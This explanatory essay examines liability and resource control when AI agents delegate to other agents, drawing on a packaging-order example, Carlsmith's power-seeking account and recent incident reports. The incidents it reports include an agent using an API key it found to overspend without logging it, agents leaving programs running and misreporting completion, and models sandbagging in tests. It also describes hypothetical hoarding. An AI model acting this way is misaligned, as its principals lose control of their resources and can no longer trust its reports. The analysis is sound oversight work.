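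Existing doctrines do not easily divide liability for the loss. A manufacturer that assembles a product normally knows which parts it has used, whereas A's developer never chose B or D. Srinivasan would require a log at every hand-off and a verifiable identity for each AI agent. Legislators would then choose among joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible. The presumption would make it easy for a victim to identify whom to sue first. But in the packaging example, it would initially make A's developer pay for a drawing that D made, which seems hard to justify unless the developer had steered A towards B.

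No 2026 decision appears to have allocated a loss along a chain of AI agents. Baker McKenzie found few American decisions that mention AI agents. Its main example is a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of a single browser agent for unauthorised access to its site. The court issued a preliminary injunction against the agent, but the injunction is on hold during an appeal. For now, predictions about longer chains rest on cases about people, banks and auction houses.

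### Liability firebreaks and bonds

A contract can fill the gap without waiting for courts. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "liability firebreaks", agreed points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. In practice, the company that runs the AI agent would have to agree to take on that liability.

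A firebreak at B would work like the New York rule. B's company would promise to pay for any fault in the packaging, whoever caused it, and would include the risk in its price. If one design in 50 led to a $6,000 reprint, the expected cost would be $120 a job, or 4 per cent of B's $3,000 fee. If B's company refused to make that promise, B would have to ask the firm before hiring D.

The promise is worth only as much as B's company can pay. The $120 estimate also assumes that mistakes occur independently. If a flaw in one widely used model spoiled a hundred customers' boxes in the same week, B's company would owe $600,000. If the AI agent instead stops at every hire, it loses much of the speed that made it useful. A firm could reduce the interruptions by requiring a firebreak only for irreversible steps, such as printing.

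Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that whoever accepts a task should first place a financial stake in escrow. The customer could challenge the work within a fixed period by posting a matching stake. If an automatic check did not settle the dispute, a panel of experts or AI agents would decide who lost their stake. An error found after that period would affect only the provider's reputation, so the period for the boxes should run until someone has folded one. A deadline of 24 hours after D delivered the artwork would probably pass before the boxes were printed.

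They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", where a human with little real control is in the chain mainly to take the blame. A manager at the firm who has ten seconds to approve each of 200 designs would be in that position. Her approval would be poor evidence that the firm had accepted the risk of a wrong fold line.

### Who pays for the $6,000 reprint

Only an agent in law can appoint a sub-agent, so this example assumes that the purchasing consultancy deploys A on the firm's behalf and that B's company is to arrange the design and printing. It also assumes that D's company was careless and that no contract limits anyone's liability.

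| Position | Who owes the firm $6,000 | Who bears the loss if B's and D's companies both fail |
|---|---|---|
| B's company was the consultancy's sub-agent | The consultancy, which can claim from B's company | The consultancy |
| B's company was a substitute agent | B's company | The firm, unless the consultancy chose B carelessly |
| B's company had no authority to hire D's company | B's company, and also the consultancy if B's company was its sub-agent | The consultancy if B's company was its sub-agent; otherwise usually the firm |

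If every company can pay, the loss should end with D's company in all three cases, because B's company can claim from D's company under the contract between them. The legal labels mainly determine who has to claim against whom and who bears the loss if a company is insolvent.

An unauthorised hire simplifies the firm's claim. B's company cannot defend itself by showing that D had an excellent record, because it should not have passed the task on. It might still argue that the loss would have happened anyway, for instance because A had sent the wrong dimensions and B would have drawn the same line.

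When the firm deploys A itself, as in the original example, it has no consultancy to claim from. Its position is then much the same as with a substitute agent, except that it has no one to blame for a careless choice of B. If B's company fails, the firm can try a negligence claim against D's company, but otherwise it will have to pay for the reprint itself.

The firm may be better off if B's company is a contractor that promised boxes that close, rather than an agent. An agent ordinarily promises reasonable care, so as an agent B's company could argue that D's company had tested its software properly and that even careful designers make mistakes. A contractor that promised boxes that close has broken its contract if they don't, however careful everyone was.

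Limits on liability can change the outcome more than any of these labels. Many service contracts cap liability at the fee. If B's company did this, the firm could recover only $3,000 of the $6,000 loss. If D's company did the same, B's company could recover only $1,000 from it. The firm would then bear $3,000, B's company $2,000, and D's company, which made the mistake, $1,000. Fees usually shrink at each step down the chain, so these caps leave most of the loss with the people furthest from the error. The firm could ask B's company for a cap based on the cost of a reprint, or have someone fold a sample box before the printer runs the other 4,999.

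## Judging whether the resources are still held for the principal

A firm may know who has to pay for a spoiled order but not whether it can use the rest of its budget. People who work on AI safety have a related concern about any AI system that gathers money, computing power or helpers, which is whether the system holds them for someone or controls them itself. A delegation chain can make these cases hard to tell apart, even if no agent in it is acting for its own benefit.

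Suppose the packaging firm has received its boxes and considers the job finished. A had given B the firm's login for a printer's website so that B could get accurate prices. B had paid for a year's access to an image service because the annual plan cost less per month. D had started a program that checks the price of card every night, with no instruction on when to stop. Each step was reasonable for the task. But the login still works, the subscription has ten months left, the program is still running, and the firm doesn't know about any of this. An AI agent that wanted to keep resources for itself might leave much the same things behind.

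### Carlsmith's account of power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) loosely defines power as whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money, computing power, skilled labour and social influence. Carlsmith argues that advanced AI systems with flawed objectives would tend to seek power because it is useful for almost any goal, and that humanity could permanently lose control as a result. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent.

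Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned if the designers did not intend it and it results from a problem with the system's objectives, rather than from a mistake. Misaligned power-seeking is misaligned behaviour that involves actively trying to gain and keep power. In his example, an AI system is supposed to send electricity to two towns, but during some storms its flawed objectives lead it to supply only one. This could do a lot of harm, but it is not power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted attempts to remove it from the grid.

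On this account, gathering resources is not in itself a bad sign. After receiving $10,000, starting three copies and hiring B, A has more money, computing power and skilled labour, but the firm wanted it to get the packaging made. Carlsmith notes that systems with good objectives also have reasons to seek power, and that those objectives can specify which kinds of power are acceptable. Kolt's AI agent with $100,000 to invest would fail at its task if it gathered no resources.

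The definition refers to what the designers intended. For a delegation chain, it should give more weight to what the principal intended, because the resources are held on the principal's behalf. A's developer, for example, may have intended A to hire freely while the firm wanted no hires at all.

The word "maintain" also matters, because the difference between holding resources and controlling them is clearest when the principal wants them back. If A holds the money for the firm, it gives the money up on request, even if that leaves the packaging unfinished. If A moves $500 to a second account in case the firm cuts the budget, it has begun to maintain power. Its only goal may be to finish the boxes, which is why Carlsmith thinks even ordinary goals can lead to power-seeking.

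How often they will do so is an empirical matter. In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left the idea too vague, and adds more conditions. The AI agent must be able to plan and carry out its plan, care about the results, and have enough time to acquire power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, has little use for stolen computers. The agent must also prefer going rogue to its best alternative, much as an employee tempted to hack the payment system would weigh the money against the risk of being caught. By these standards, A has little to gain from hoarding during a job that lasts a few days, while an AI agent instructed to help a company grow over five years has more to gain.

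Carlsmith mostly considers single systems, but he allows that several systems can together pursue a goal that none of them has individually. In his example, one system proposes business plans, another predicts their earnings, another predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another divides the chosen plan into tasks. No single system aims to increase the company's earnings, but together they do. Somebody designed that combination to work as a whole, which isn't true of A, B and D, so their chain is probably more likely to lose track of the firm's money than to accumulate it.

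### Three views of holding and controlling

On the entitlement view, resources are held for the principal as long as the principal has a legal right to them. This view handles the case well where a bank blocks the firm's account for a week because it suspects fraud. Neither the firm nor A can use the $10,000 during that week, but the money still belongs to the firm, and nobody would say A had taken control of it.

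The entitlement view fails in the case that worries Carlsmith, where an AI system takes resources for itself. If A moves the $10,000 to a digital wallet that only A has the key to, and then ignores every request to return it, the firm still has a right to the money, and A cannot own anything. If legal rights decided the matter, no AI system could ever control resources for itself, however completely it had taken them.

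It can also be unclear who has the rights to a resource. Blycha and colleagues point out that the technical protocols for AI agents do not settle who owns the data and other valuable things the agents produce. If D makes a reusable box template while working on the firm's order, the firm, B's company and D's company might all claim it.

On the recall view, a resource is still held for the principal if the principal can get it back in practice, whoever owns it. This gives the right answer about the wallet but a poor one about ordinary spending. Suppose A follows its instructions and pays $4,000 for boxes that are already being printed. The firm cannot get the $4,000 back, but nothing has gone wrong, because it will receive the boxes.

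Recall may also depend on the AI agent's cooperation. A firm that can cancel A's access at the bank has more control than one that has to ask A to return the money, even if A has always complied. Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which shapes what an AI agent is able to do, from "motivation control", which shapes what it wants to do. He thinks safety will need both, just as societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong. But a firm that wants to know whether it still controls its money should count only what it could recover without A's help.

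Under the purpose view, whether an AI agent holds a resource for its principal depends on what the agent is using it for. Suppose the firm rents computers for A, and at night A uses them to run jobs for its developer. Under the other two views, A still holds the computers for the firm, because the firm has the legal right to them and can shut them down at any moment. The purpose view explains why A was not holding them for the firm overnight.

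Judging by purpose works badly when the helper is overconfident. Suppose A refuses to return the $10,000 because it has calculated that the firm would spend it on worse boxes. As far as A can tell, it is using the money for the firm's benefit, but the firm has lost control of the money. Purposes are also hard to check. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they cite tests in which models deliberately underperformed or detected that they were being evaluated. A's own statement of its purpose would therefore be weak evidence.

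The recall view is the best starting point, because the firm can test it by trying to get something back. Once the firm has agreed to buy something, it should apply the test to that thing instead of the money. Legal rights still matter if recall fails and the firm has to go to court. Purpose matters most for resources like the rented computers, which the firm could take back at any time but has no obvious reason to check.

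### Scattered resources and hired agents

A critic could object that the principal can lose resources without any AI system controlling them. Suppose A's copies open 100 prepaid accounts with data and design services, put $50 in each and spend half of it, leaving $25 in each account and $2,500 in total. If each refund takes 45 minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, recovering $25 costs $30, so the firm will probably abandon the money. No AI agent has taken it, and perhaps none has a list of all the accounts.

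The objection is correct. Some resources are neither held for the principal nor controlled by an AI system, because they are simply lost. The firm is $2,500 poorer whether the resources are lost or controlled by an AI system, but the danger to other people is different. Carlsmith makes a similar contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. Likewise, no one is trying to stop the firm from closing its 100 accounts. Forgotten accounts and logins can still make later power-seeking easier, because an attacker or another AI agent may find and use them.

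It is also debatable whether hired agents are themselves a resource that A has acquired. Carlsmith counts skilled labour as a useful resource, and his examples of power-seeking include making backup copies, creating new AI systems and getting humans to do things. By that standard A gains something when it hires, but how much depends on which agent it hires. A copy of A works for nobody else, so it is a resource much like the computer it runs on. B's company has other customers and may refuse further work, so A gains only a claim to $3,000 worth of design work.

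A human worker can refuse too, but may need the income. Tomašev and colleagues note that ride-hailing and logistics companies already use software to allocate tasks and set performance targets, and cite research linking this to stress and worse jobs. An AI agent that hired thousands of people on similar terms could have considerable power over them without owning anything.

### Agents that kept running or spending

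Public evidence of downstream agents carrying on after their task had ended is thin, and much of it comes from users' own accounts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers gave AI agents email, chat and file access and then tried to make them fail, describes a fairly close example. Someone other than their owners told two agents to keep answering each other's messages. The agents did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens (the small pieces of text by which providers measure use), and designed a procedure for coordinating with each other.

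In another test, an agent that was supposed to monitor a file started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. The researchers provoked this behaviour, so the study shows that it can happen but not how often. But when they asked the same agent to check its files until nothing was changing, it stopped after about three minutes.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger set of complaints, identifying 6,623 instances in 163,487 Reddit posts in which an AI agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The largest category, at 15.4 per cent, was agents that kept running without making progress. Only 0.6 per cent of instances involved unauthorised delegation, such as starting unnecessary helpers or giving them too many permissions. These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, and the largest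 category does not separate agents that got stuck from agents that had finished. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the failures people considered most serious were also those they thought hardest to notice.

Some of the reported overspending happened while the task was still in progress. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes dividing an image and video job among ten coding agents. When one agent reached its subscription limit, it wrote programs that used a separate paid account, whose key it had found in the project's files. The programs spent about $453 in a day. None of this appeared in the agent's log, and the user discovered it on the billing page. The month's bill was $812, despite the user's $600 limit.

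That case is a good test of the three views. Under the entitlement and purpose views, there is little wrong, because the programs used the user's own account to do the user's own job. The recall view shows the problem, which is that the user could not stop the spending because they did not know about it.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, describes a much larger bill. A request to check a user interface reportedly led to 826 further tasks and an estimated $78,000 of computing. The story relies on one user's account, and the money was spent on a job that kept growing rather than one that had ended.

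Software can now prevent some of this. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* (2026) describes a token budget that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 in a test version of its coding tool. All the agents in one session share the budget and have to stop when it runs out. A similar budget would limit A's copies, but probably not a program that one of them had written to use a different account.

How much an AI agent spends is a poor guide to whether its principal has lost control. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that about 100 coding agents run by a team of three used $1.3 million of computing in 30 days. The team could see the total on its dashboard, and OpenAI, which employs the project's creator, covered the cost. The people responsible had more control over that $1.3 million than the forum user had over $453. At the average price per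 token in the $1.3 million bill, the nine-day conversation between two agents would have cost about 13 cents.

### An audit of each link

The firm can check its own chain by answering three questions about each link:

1. Can the firm identify the resource?
2. Can it find out what the agent is doing with it?
3. Can it get the resource back in time?

To identify a resource, the firm needs to know what it is, how much there is and which company has it. If the firm doesn't know that D's company has $1,000, it cannot answer the other two questions.

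The agent's own log is not enough to answer the second question, as the forum user found.

"In time" means before the agent uses the resource up or passes it on. If a stop notice takes a day to reach D's company and D will pay a printer's deposit in six hours, the firm cannot stop the payment in time, even if D's company is willing to help. The firm can measure the delay with a drill. It could cancel one copy's access without warning and time how long the copy can keep placing orders, or ask B's company to return $100 and see when the money arrives.

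If all three answers are yes, the agent is still holding the resource for the firm. If any answer is no, the firm has lost some control, though an AI agent has not necessarily gained it. The firm should suspect power-seeking if an agent moves the resource after being asked to return it, hides it, or creates a reserve that nobody asked for.

One person cannot do this for hundreds of links. Tomašev and colleagues call this problem "span of control", a management term for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They think it is crucial to establish how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Until somebody knows, the firm could start with the largest sums and anything it cannot replace.

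The table applies the audit to the $10,000, assuming that the money starts in the firm's own account and that A pays B's company $3,000 in advance. B's company is the firm's agent and keeps the $3,000 in a separate account. B then pays D's company $1,000 in advance without telling the firm.

| Moment | Can the firm identify it? | Can it find out what the agent is doing with it? | Can it get it back in time? |
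|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hire | Yes, all $10,000 | Yes, from bank records and A's log | Yes, by cancelling A's access |
| After B is hired | Yes: $7,000 in its own account and $3,000 with B's company | $7,000 directly; $3,000 only through reports from B's company | $7,000 at once; $3,000 only if B's company acts before B spends it |
| After D is paid | $9,000; it does not know where the other $1,000 is | $7,000 directly; $2,000 through reports; $1,000 not at all | $7,000 at once; $2,000 if B's company acts in time; $1,000 probably not |

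When A hires B, the amount the firm can recover without anyone's help falls from $10,000 to $7,000. It does not fall again when B pays D's company, but because B did not mention the payment, the firm no longer knows where a tenth of its budget is. No AI agent in the example has sought power, and B was simply paying for help.

A contract term requiring B's company to report every hire would improve the firm's position in the last row. The firm would then know that D had the $1,000 and could ask how D was using it. It might still be unable to recover the money once D had started work, but it would know that it was getting design work in return.

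If B's company is a contractor, the $3,000 no longer belongs to the firm, so the firm should audit the design instead. It can ask to see the current draft, find out who is working on it and check whether the firm could use it if B's company stopped work today. The product drawings that A sent to B need a separate row, where the answer to the third question can never be a definite yes.
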